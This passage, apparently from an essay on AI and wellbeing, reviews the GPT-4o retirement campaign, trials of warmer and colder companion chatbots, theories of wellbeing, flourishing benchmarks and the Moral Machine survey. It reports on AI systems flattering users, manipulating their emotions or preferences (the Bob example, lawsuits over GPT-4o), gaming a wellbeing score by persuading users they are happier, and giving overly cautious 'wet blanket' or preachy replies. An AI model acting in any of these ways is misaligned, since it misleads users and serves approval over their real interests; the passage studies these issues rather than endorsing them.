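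The difference matters for OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less. A system trained on longer-term outcomes learns to avoid clickbait, because the loss of trust eventually lowers its score. In Bob's case, training on longer-term outcomes makes things worse. He never regrets becoming a conspiracy theorist, so his satisfaction next year counts in favour of what the AI did to him.

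### Which self to serve

Judging everything by what the person wanted before the AI had any influence would protect Bob, but it would stop other people from changing their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served Charlie's initial preferences would encourage those patterns even if he was about to start questioning them.

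Serving a person's earlier self can also make their later self miserable. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that stayed faithful to the original Derek's wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count, and find fault with all of them. The most cautious is their own suggestion that an AI should influence someone only if every self that person could become would prefer the result to having no AI at all. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But it also rules out much good influence, because an objection from one possible self is enough, and in Bob's case it would prevent the AI from doing anything.

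The numbers alone aren't enough to tell which influence is acceptable. The same table could describe someone who rates a swimming lesson at −100 while dreading it and each lesson at +100 once they can swim, but most people would want the AI to encourage the lessons. The cases differ because swimming is good for the person and conspiracy theories aren't. That is a judgment about wellbeing, and we can't derive it from the person's changing preferences.

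The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats the problem as one of fairness between selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he compares a person's past, present and future selves to members of a group who disagree, and proposes deciding by a weighted average of what they value. Showing Bob conspiracy theories twice is worth 0 if his first and last selves count equally, −40 if the first self has 60% of the weight, and +40 if the last self does.

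So the decision depends on the weights. Pettigrew was mainly concerned with people making choices about their own lives. Giving the later Bob much weight is harder to justify when a company's system created him and the company profits from his approval. He also won't exist unless the AI shows Bob the material, so it is odd to count his wishes as a reason for showing it.

The social theorist Jon Elster looked instead at how preferences form. His *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. What a person wants has shifted to match what they can get, and they didn't choose the change. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less. Sen's objection to relying on revealed preferences, that people can become reconciled to having little, concerns adaptive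 preferences.

Someone with nobody to talk to might come to value a chatbot in the same way. Their satisfaction would be real, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot was as good for them as a friend would be, because they had no friend to compare it with.

But the origin of a preference doesn't always determine whether it should count. People acquire most of their tastes without choosing them, including tastes in food and music that nobody thinks a company should override. A less strict test is whether the person would keep the preference after learning where it came from. A preference that passes this test is a kind of idealised preference. The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o came closer to passing it than one might expect.

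### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*.

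*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user said they had lost a partner in a creative business without notice, and another credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression. Others objected to losing the choice, including one who compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away" while claiming to know what the child wants.

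*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period and 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of these posts, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. About 37% of this group mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count in two categories. Both Wu and Lai sampled only people who used the campaign's hashtag. Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts, and Wu relied on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, to classify the posts.

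OpenAI had withdrawn the April update more than three months before the first protests, so these users weren't asking for it back. Some campaigners now want OpenAI to release the March 2025 version. OpenAI had publicly explained how users' ratings may have made the model flatter people, so users who had followed the story knew about the problem and still wanted GPT-4o. These users' requests were stated preferences, which many had formed over months of use, and they deserve more weight than a thumbs-up.

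Some observers draw the opposite conclusion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the attachment a safety concern. The paper also suggests reading the campaign as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

Bob's case shows why the warning is reasonable, since a system that had changed people for the worse could leave them defending it. But people also protest when they lose something that was good for them, so the protest on its own is not evidence of harm. People who grieved may also have had good reasons to object. The business owner, for example, had lost a working tool, whatever else they felt about it. Researchers would have to follow users over time, as trials of companion chatbots have begun to do, to find out whether the attachment was good for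 them.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had absorbed what users liked about it and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be half a million people, based on the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April 2025. Petitioners disputed the percentage, arguing that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all and that paying users had to switch back by hand after the system moved them to GPT-5. If so, the figure was a poor measure of revealed preference, because people can reveal a preference only among the options they have.

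OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions. More than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. By October 2026, the main petition had 23,930 signatures, according to *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* on the Chinese technology site ITHome. Some campaigners were by then asking only that OpenAI promise not to delete the model, and the company had not replied.

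The same article mentions lawsuits against OpenAI, including seven from November 2025 that allege GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. If those claims are true, the model harmed some people while others credit it with saving them. A company deciding whether to keep or withdraw a model for everyone has to weigh one group against the other, and average approval would not help.

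If the campaign fades, that won't prove that its members were wrong about what they had lost, since they may have come to value it less because they couldn't have it.

### Warmth without agreement

Later models appear to be less sycophantic. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table of test results in which lower scores mean less sycophancy, gives GPT-4o 14.5, the main GPT-5 model 5.2 and the GPT-5 reasoning model 4. OpenAI has since retired those GPT-5 models from ChatGPT too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

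That caveat points to a weakness in any score that counts only unwarranted agreement, because a model could get a perfect score by disagreeing with everyone. One user quoted in Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* found GPT-5.2 "so patronising" because it kept trying to calm things down, and OpenAI has promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses". A fair test would also count the times a user was right and the model failed to say so.

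Companies may be able to make a model less flattering without making it colder. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, half of the replies had warm, human-like wording and half had neutral, machine-like wording. How right people thought they were and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the reply endorsed what they had done, while the wording made no significant difference. The experiment used single replies to imagined disputes, so warmth might have more influence over months of conversation. But it suggests that OpenAI could have kept much of what people missed in GPT-4o while training the model to disagree more often. For example, a reply to the resigning user can be kind about the argument with the manager and still ask how they will pay next month's rent.

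## A month with a companion chatbot: measuring wellbeing

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race, and randomly assigned them to warmer or colder versions of the same model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The study needed several weeks because asking people after one conversation can't show whether a friendly chatbot is good for them. It needed random assignment because a chatbot's loyal users chose it, which makes them a biased sample.

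Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the two groups are weaker evidence than comparisons within each group.

### Setting the friendliness

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues looked for a steering vector, a list of numbers that would make the model friendlier when they added it to the activations at one layer. They collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. In the trial,

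steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

where λ sets the dose. There were five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1, the model joked, claimed feelings and life experience, and told users about itself. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was ordinary Llama-3.1-70B, a model anyone can download.

The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be warm, because users can override an instruction during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of friendliness, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

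The warmer settings were realistic. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as friendly as Llama at λ = 0.28.

They also randomly assigned half the participants to talk about emotional and personal matters and half to talk about UK policy, and randomly gave half a model with memory of earlier conversations. Memory made almost no difference to how much people liked the model or how they were doing afterwards. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a five-day trial at Google DeepMind with 992 people, where closeness to the model depended more on repeated conversations than on the information it had about the user.

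### Liking and wanting

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the pull towards having it again. The two usually go together, but not always. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, make no effort to get food, yet they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. In addiction the opposite happens, and people keep wanting a drug that they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether friendly AI has a similar but milder effect.

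The table compares the friendlier versions (λ above 0) with the colder ones (λ below 0). Ratings and mood are in points out of 100.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Friendlier minus colder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagingness | Rating from "boring" to "engaging" after every conversation | +11 at first, +4 by the twentieth |
| Helpfulness | Rating after every conversation | +0.2, not significant |
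| Mood | Grid that people marked before and after each emotional conversation | +2.5 |
| Distress at parting | Weekly agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | Three statements each week, about connection, awareness and understanding | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | Rating at the start and end of the month | +5.8 |
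| Emotional health | Questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing at the start and end | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | Questionnaires on loneliness and social ties at the start and end | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

About half of the drop in the friendlier versions' lead in engagingness came from people tiring of the warmth, which lowered those versions' ratings by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from people getting used to the colder versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per conversation, or nearly 4 points over the month. A company that trains its model on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate the long-run appeal of friendliness by a factor of nearly three.

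Even at first, engagement and attachment both peaked at λ = 0.5, and people found the warmer model at λ = 1 less appealing. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the unease people feel about robots that look almost human.

The evidence is less clear for wanting than for liking. Distress at parting rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the friendlier versions. But the rise came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, and some of it may have been sadness at the end of a paid routine that 93% of them said they had enjoyed.

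The researchers therefore added a test that did not depend on what people said about their feelings. They told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the model only once. But people did not say goodbye significantly more often to the friendlier versions as a group than to the colder ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

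Kirk and colleagues also fitted one trend to each person's liking for the chatbot and another to their distress at parting from it. Both rose for 45% of people, as might happen at the start of an ordinary friendship. For 23%, liking fell while distress rose, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a friendlier version instead of a colder one. The estimate rises to one more for every 11 when people who use a friendlier version and talk about emotional matters are compared with people who discuss policy with a cold one. However, the categories depend only on the direction of the two trends, so someone whose liking fell by a point while their distress rose by a point counts the same as someone in serious trouble.

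The margin of error on emotional health was 0.05 standard deviations either way, so friendliness had at most a very small average effect. People who spent the month discussing emotional topics ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy. But they were doing about as well as people who had had a single conversation, while the policy group was doing somewhat better. This suggests that the gap came more from a benefit of discussing policy than from harm caused by discussing emotional topics, though it isn't clear why a month of discussing policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

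### Trials with a group that carried on as usual

Kirk and colleagues' main results compare versions of a chatbot with each other, so they would not show a benefit or harm that was the same for every version.

In a French trial reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. The chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that 12,365 people took part and that the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes prolong brooding and leave people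 slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

A trial of that size can detect effects too small for any one participant to notice, so the consistent direction of the results doesn't mean the harm was large. Participants also knew which group they were in. Being told to confide in a machine every day could remind someone that they have nobody else to confide in, which might not happen to someone who starts using a chatbot on their own initiative.

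Some trials have found benefits, mostly over shorter periods or with a different kind of product. Julian De Freitas and colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that companion apps relieve loneliness. In one of their experiments, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 every day for a week, according to De Freitas in To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?*. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), adds that a companion relieved loneliness more than YouTube or journaling did, and about as much as a human stranger did. This seems to be because people felt heard.

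A chatbot can bring relief over a week but no benefit over a month. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 first-semester students text either a chatbot or a fellow student, or write a sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. Texting the chatbot improved students' mood straight afterwards, according to PsyPost, but they did not report less loneliness than the journal writers. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% with a fellow student and 2% with either the chatbot or the journal. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of texting a person because, according to the review, the paired students had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats.

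In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found wider benefits over six weeks. They randomly assigned 486 American students to an app called Flourish or a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks how the student feels and suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk. Students with the app reported more positive feelings, a stronger sense of belonging and a larger drop in loneliness, but depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

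The effects on belonging and loneliness were small. Students on a waiting list also know they are missing something, which can make any app look good. Three authors have ties to the company that makes the app, including De Freitas, who advises it and owns shares. Still, a chatbot that encourages students to connect with other people could plausibly reduce loneliness more than one that keeps them talking to it. The trial's results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

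Good advice might improve people's lives even if company doesn't. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, including Kirk, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). They had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, whom the chatbot had also advised, apparently without being asked. Even for the most severe problems, the figure was 62%.

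People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, but there was no difference at the follow-up. People who followed the advice were doing better than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Acting on any suggestion may be good for people, or people who are already improving may be more likely to act. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers assigned the conversations at random, but participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice.

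### What happens to heavy users

A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI raised the same difficulty. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. Newspapers mostly reported that the people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it, as in The Star's *Generative AI* (2025). Although the trial was randomised, that finding is observational, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. Heavy use could have made people lonelier, or people who were already lonely could have used ChatGPT more.

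Following people for longer helps to establish whether chatbot use or low wellbeing came first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and other personas, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it intensively at first tended to continue and to use it more for companionship. People who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

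This would fit the idea that chatbots displace human company. But the researchers measured in-person contact and later wellbeing at the same time, so low wellbeing might have kept people at home with their phones. The estimated effects are also small, and the 37% who answered the second survey may differ from those who didn't.

The answer can even depend on the questionnaire. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*,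 found a similar difference between measures among 467 people who talk to AI socially. Those with closer bonds to an AI were much more likely to say it gave them care and belonging, but their general loneliness was hardly different.

### What each theory of wellbeing would conclude

Questionnaires like these were not built to represent philosophers' theories, but each fits some theories better than others.

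| What people answer | Where it appears | Closest theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How they feel right now | Kirk and colleagues' mood grid | Pleasure |
| How often they felt cheerful, calm or rested in the last two weeks | WHO-5, a wellbeing scale that both British trials used | Pleasure, as people remember it |
| How satisfied they are with their life | French trial | Desire, since people compare their life with the one they want |
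| Whether they lack companionship | UCLA loneliness scale in Kirk and colleagues' trial | Desire for company, or the pain of lacking it |
| How many relatives and friends they could call on for help | Lubben scale in Kirk and colleagues' trial | Objective list |
| Whether they have good relationships, meaning and control over their life | Thriving inventory in Zhang and colleagues' survey | Objective list |

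Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters would find little reason in Kirk and colleagues' trial to prefer the friendlier model. It improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than the colder one, but if that difference lasted for 20 minutes of a 16-hour day, it raised the day's average by only about 0.05 points (2.5 × 20/960). The advantage also shrank over the month, and the distress at parting has to be subtracted from it.

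The same trial looks better to a desire theorist, at least at first. The friendlier versions left people more eager for AI companionship in future, and a company that offered it would be giving them something they want. But the conversations had helped create that desire. Derek Parfit's example shows why this matters. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and then supplies all you need for the rest of your life. The drug gives you no pleasure. If your life goes better the more of your desires are satisfied, the addiction has done you a great deal of good, which is hard to believe.

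Parfit's remedy was to count only desires about one's life as a whole. Most people would rather not become addicted to a drug, even if they could always get more of it. On this version of the theory, participants' sadness in the fourth week matters less than whether, before the trial, they would have wanted to become so attached. Someone who had hoped to find a companion might have wanted that, and for them the trial would have been a success until the researchers ended it.

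An objective list theorist would look first at friendship. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's ties to others did not measurably change, but participants with the friendlier versions moved 14 points towards describing the AI as a friend. Whether this is a gain depends on whether an AI can be a friend. Li thinks chatbots lack reciprocity, because "you never have the chance to give something back". If friendship requires reciprocity, feeling understood by a chatbot would not count as having a friend. Nor would it count for a philosopher who thinks the user has simply made a mistake. Most lists also include knowledge, and the friendlier versions made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious. If that belief is false, holding it made them worse off, even if it was pleasant.

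In the French results, life satisfaction fell, mood worsened, and people were more often alone at dinner, so the month counts against the chatbots under all three theories. The choice between theories matters most when people want something more strongly without being happier or better connected, which is roughly what Kirk and colleagues found.

### Happiness in the moment and in memory

Even people who agree that happiness is what matters have to decide when to measure it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced happiness, how someone feels from moment to moment, from remembered happiness, how they judge the experience afterwards.

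In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another round, the same people did this again, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The longer round included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, yet 69% chose it when asked which they would rather repeat. People seem to judge an experience largely by its worst moment and its end, and to give little weight to how long it lasted.

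Kirk and colleagues' mood grid measures something close to experienced happiness, but only in the minutes around each conversation, and only for people who discussed emotional topics. The WHO-5 covers the whole day, but people fill it in from memory, and in this trial they did so just as they were losing access to the model. A trial that prompted people on their phones at random times throughout the month to report how they felt would measure experienced happiness better than either.

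If a company judges wellbeing only by what users remember, it can improve its results by ending every conversation on a high note. If it counts only how users feel in the moment, a chatbot that fills a lonely person's evenings with mild amusement does very well, even if that person later thinks they wasted the year. Kahneman came to believe that an account of wellbeing has to include both, because people care about how they feel and about being satisfied with their lives, but he did not say how to weigh one against the other.

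### Grading AI on flourishing

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes making human flourishing a main test of success for AI, in place of stand-ins such as engagement and revenue. It builds on the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's questionnaire, which asks people about their happiness, health, meaning in life, character, relationships and finances. This is close to an objective list, although it includes happiness and relies heavily on self-reports.

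A measure with several parts needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a chatbot leaves its users with scores of 90 for happiness, 90 for health and 10 for relationships. The ordinary average is 63, which looks acceptable. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is 43 because the low score pulls it down sharply. Ruan and colleagues want safeguards that go further, so that gains in one part of life cannot offset an unacceptable loss in another.

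A company could use such a measure to grade what a model writes. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues published in 2025, does this with 1,229 questions and uses other language models to grade many of the answers. It is cheap to run, but a model can write good answers about friendship while its users remain isolated. In the advice trial, reviewers judged only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages potentially harmful and most people followed the advice, but it helped them no more than a chat about hobbies did.

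Measuring what happens to users is more informative and much harder. A trial needs about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, or fewer if it adjusts for how they were doing at the start. A large company has enough users to run such a trial before making a new personality the default.

Training on the results would be even harder. A month of conversations produces one change in a questionnaire score, so nobody could tell which of hundreds of replies caused it. The model might also learn to raise the score without improving anyone's life, for example by persuading users that they are happier than they are. Ruan and colleagues say their proposal is not a "ready-made universal reward function".

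### Who defines a good life

Measuring flourishing also means choosing what it includes. VanderWeele's questionnaire has no section on religion, while the Flourishing AI Benchmark includes faith and spirituality, and Ruan and colleagues add spiritual and planetary wellbeing. An atheist could fairly ask why a chatbot should lose marks for neglecting their spiritual life, and a recluse could ask the same about friendships. If a company trains its model to promote its own definition of flourishing, hundreds of millions of people will get advice that favours one idea of how to live, and few will notice.

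The usual reply is that a company can't avoid having such an influence. Meta's decisions produced Llama's ordinary level of warmth, and Kirk and colleagues showed that changing this level alters how attached people become. A company that trains on users' approval has also adopted a view about what is good for them, and a written list at least gives people something to object to. Ruan and colleagues add that the public should help specify what counts as flourishing.

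I think this reply succeeds against companies that claim to be neutral, but it doesn't justify overriding what a particular user wants.

The case for paternalism here is weak. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the chatbot's friendliness made no measurable difference to the average participant's health, so a company that removed it for everyone would take away something people enjoy for no proven benefit. The case is stronger for people already in distress, whom these trials mostly did not study.

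A milder option is for a company to make a moderately reserved model the default, tell users what the trials found, and let them choose a warmer one. Kirk and colleagues suggest giving users this kind of control, but warn that choosing a personality is less superficial than it looks, because a month with a warm model can make people want more AI companionship.

Governments can also set the standard by law, as China has done with its 2026 rules on human-like AI services. In December 2025, its internet regulator published a draft that required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and barred them from designing a service to replace social interaction or make users dependent. The regulator was in effect applying an objective list, since the draft protected contact with other people whether or not a user wanted it.

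The two-hour limit is far longer than anything Kirk and colleagues tested, since their participants talked for ten minutes at most. But a reminder is easy to justify even on weak evidence, because a contented user can dismiss it in a second. The draft also expected companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they had become. This is harder to defend, because companies would have to monitor people's most private conversations, including those of people who are doing fine.

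## The Moral Machine and kidney allocation: moral rules from surveys

The chatbots in the earlier cases mainly affected the people who used them. A self-driving car can also kill a stranger, and a kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another, so learning what a single user wants is not enough. Several research groups have asked many people to choose between victims or between patients in such cases, then fitted moral rules to the answers.

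### Forty million decisions

In June 2016, researchers at the MIT Media Lab launched the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. In one dilemma, a car that stays on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories.

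Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and each of the others focused on the victims' age, gender, fitness, social status, species or number. The site also varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Varying all nine factors let the researchers estimate how much each one mattered on average. For age, the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old. Every choice spared one group and killed the other, so this difference means that visitors spared the young about 75% of the time.

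Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Nearly half a million visitors reported their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any preference.

Countries differed more in how strong their preferences were. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by the similarity of their answers, which produced three clusters:

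- The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also strongly preferred to spare women and fit people, and had a weaker preference than others for sparing humans over pets.

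Some of these differences correlate with living conditions. Respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less forgiving of jaywalkers, and respondents in more unequal countries favoured high-status victims more. Awad and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. But if people come to value executives above homeless people because they live with inequality, that preference is a poor basis for a moral rule, for much the same reason that Sen distrusted the contentment of people who have learned to expect little.

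### Turning answers into votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the website's data to build a system that could choose in dilemmas nobody had voted on. Three of the Moral Machine's researchers took part. The system works in four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers had 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million voters, or about 14 each.
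2. The system fits a model to each voter's answers. It learns how much weight the voter gives to each feature, such as the number of victims or their ages, and can then score any outcome.
3. It combines the individual models into one summary model.
4. When a car faces a real dilemma, the system uses the summary model to predict how voters would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

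The choice of voting rule makes little difference in the fourth step, although different rules can in general pick different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for the kinds of summary model they consider, the outcome with the highest typical score is always at least a joint winner under any rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

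But the proof applies to the summary model, which may already contradict the majority of voters. For example, a car might have to hit either a child or two adults. In two voters' models, sparing the child scores 1 point higher, and in a third voter's model, sparing the adults scores 4 points higher. A majority vote would save the child. But if the summary averages the three models, sparing the adults leads by two thirds of a point, and every standard rule will select it. In models like these, a bigger lead means the voter chooses more predictably, so the third voter gains influence by answering the same way every time.

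Noothigattu and colleagues intended the vote as a last resort, for when a car can't technically avoid the dilemma and no law determines the answer. They argued that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, so a designer who can't wait for the true principles can use society's opinion as an approximation. They also quote an earlier suggestion that combining many people's views could be morally better than relying on any one person's, because individual mistakes would cancel out. This works for mistakes that point in different directions, but not for a bias that most voters share.

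### Who answered

The Moral Machine's visitors were volunteers. Awad and colleagues think these volunteers were probably similar to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people interested in driverless cars, and warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what a society prefers. Each of the 130 countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents, so if every respondent counts equally, the largest group has more than 4,000 times the weight of the smallest.

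In the survey's defence, Awad and colleagues note that countries with similar cultures gave similar answers. A country's cultural distance from the United States correlated at 0.49 with the distance between its answers and American ones. The differences between countries are therefore probably not just noise. The correlation is weaker evidence that any country's average is right, because keen internet users in two countries could differ from each other in the same way as the two populations do and still be unlike the rest of their own country.

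Two critics of the experiment, Bigman and Gray (2020), provide better evidence. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they surveyed 2,352 people in samples chosen to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain. When they forced people to choose between victims, as the Moral Machine had, the results closely matched its worldwide averages. So using volunteers probably did little to distort the main results in those two countries, though nobody has shown the same for the countries with a hundred respondents.

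An unrepresentative sample is a bigger problem for the voting system than for the survey. A researcher can correct a survey with a better sample, but in the voting system the website's visitors are the electorate, and their votes could decide what happens to a pedestrian who never heard of the site.

### The missing option

Bigman and Gray's main objection was that the Moral Machine never let people say that a car should treat everyone equally. In their first study, about half of the participants had to choose between options such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the two groups equally. In the forced-choice group, 87.7% saved women, while 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

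Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the wording had contributed to this result, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately and make it much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but most people still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status.

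Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the website. After the dilemmas, 585,531 users adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, and the middle of each slider meant equal treatment.

| Feature | Forced choices on the Moral Machine | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option | Moral Machine sliders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Strongly favour the young | About 80% treat equally | Favour the young |
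| Gender | Weakly favour women | 92.6% ignore it | Equal treatment most common |
| Fitness | Weakly favour the fit | 88.8% ignore it | Equal treatment most common |
| Social status | Favour high status | 84.7% ignore it | Equal treatment most common |
| Crossing legally | Favour the law-abiding | 53.1% favour the law-abiding | Favour the law-abiding |

The figure for age comes from Bigman and Gray's first study, and their other figures come from the second. The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Bigman and Gray's objection succeeds on gender, fitness and status, because even the Moral Machine's own users mostly wanted equal treatment when they could choose it. Awad and colleagues concede that answers to the dilemmas may have reflected a bias against low-status victims that users would be unhappy to see a car act on.

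The real disagreement is about age, and neither method settles it. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on their earlier choices. This may have kept some people near the starting position, although the pattern was similar among users who had moved the relevant slider. In a third study by Bigman and Gray, 89.9% of people preferred a car that considered only things like the number of victims to one that also considered age, gender and status. But the second car combined all the personal features, so someone who wanted to protect children and ignore gender could not say so.

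### When the popular answer may be wrong

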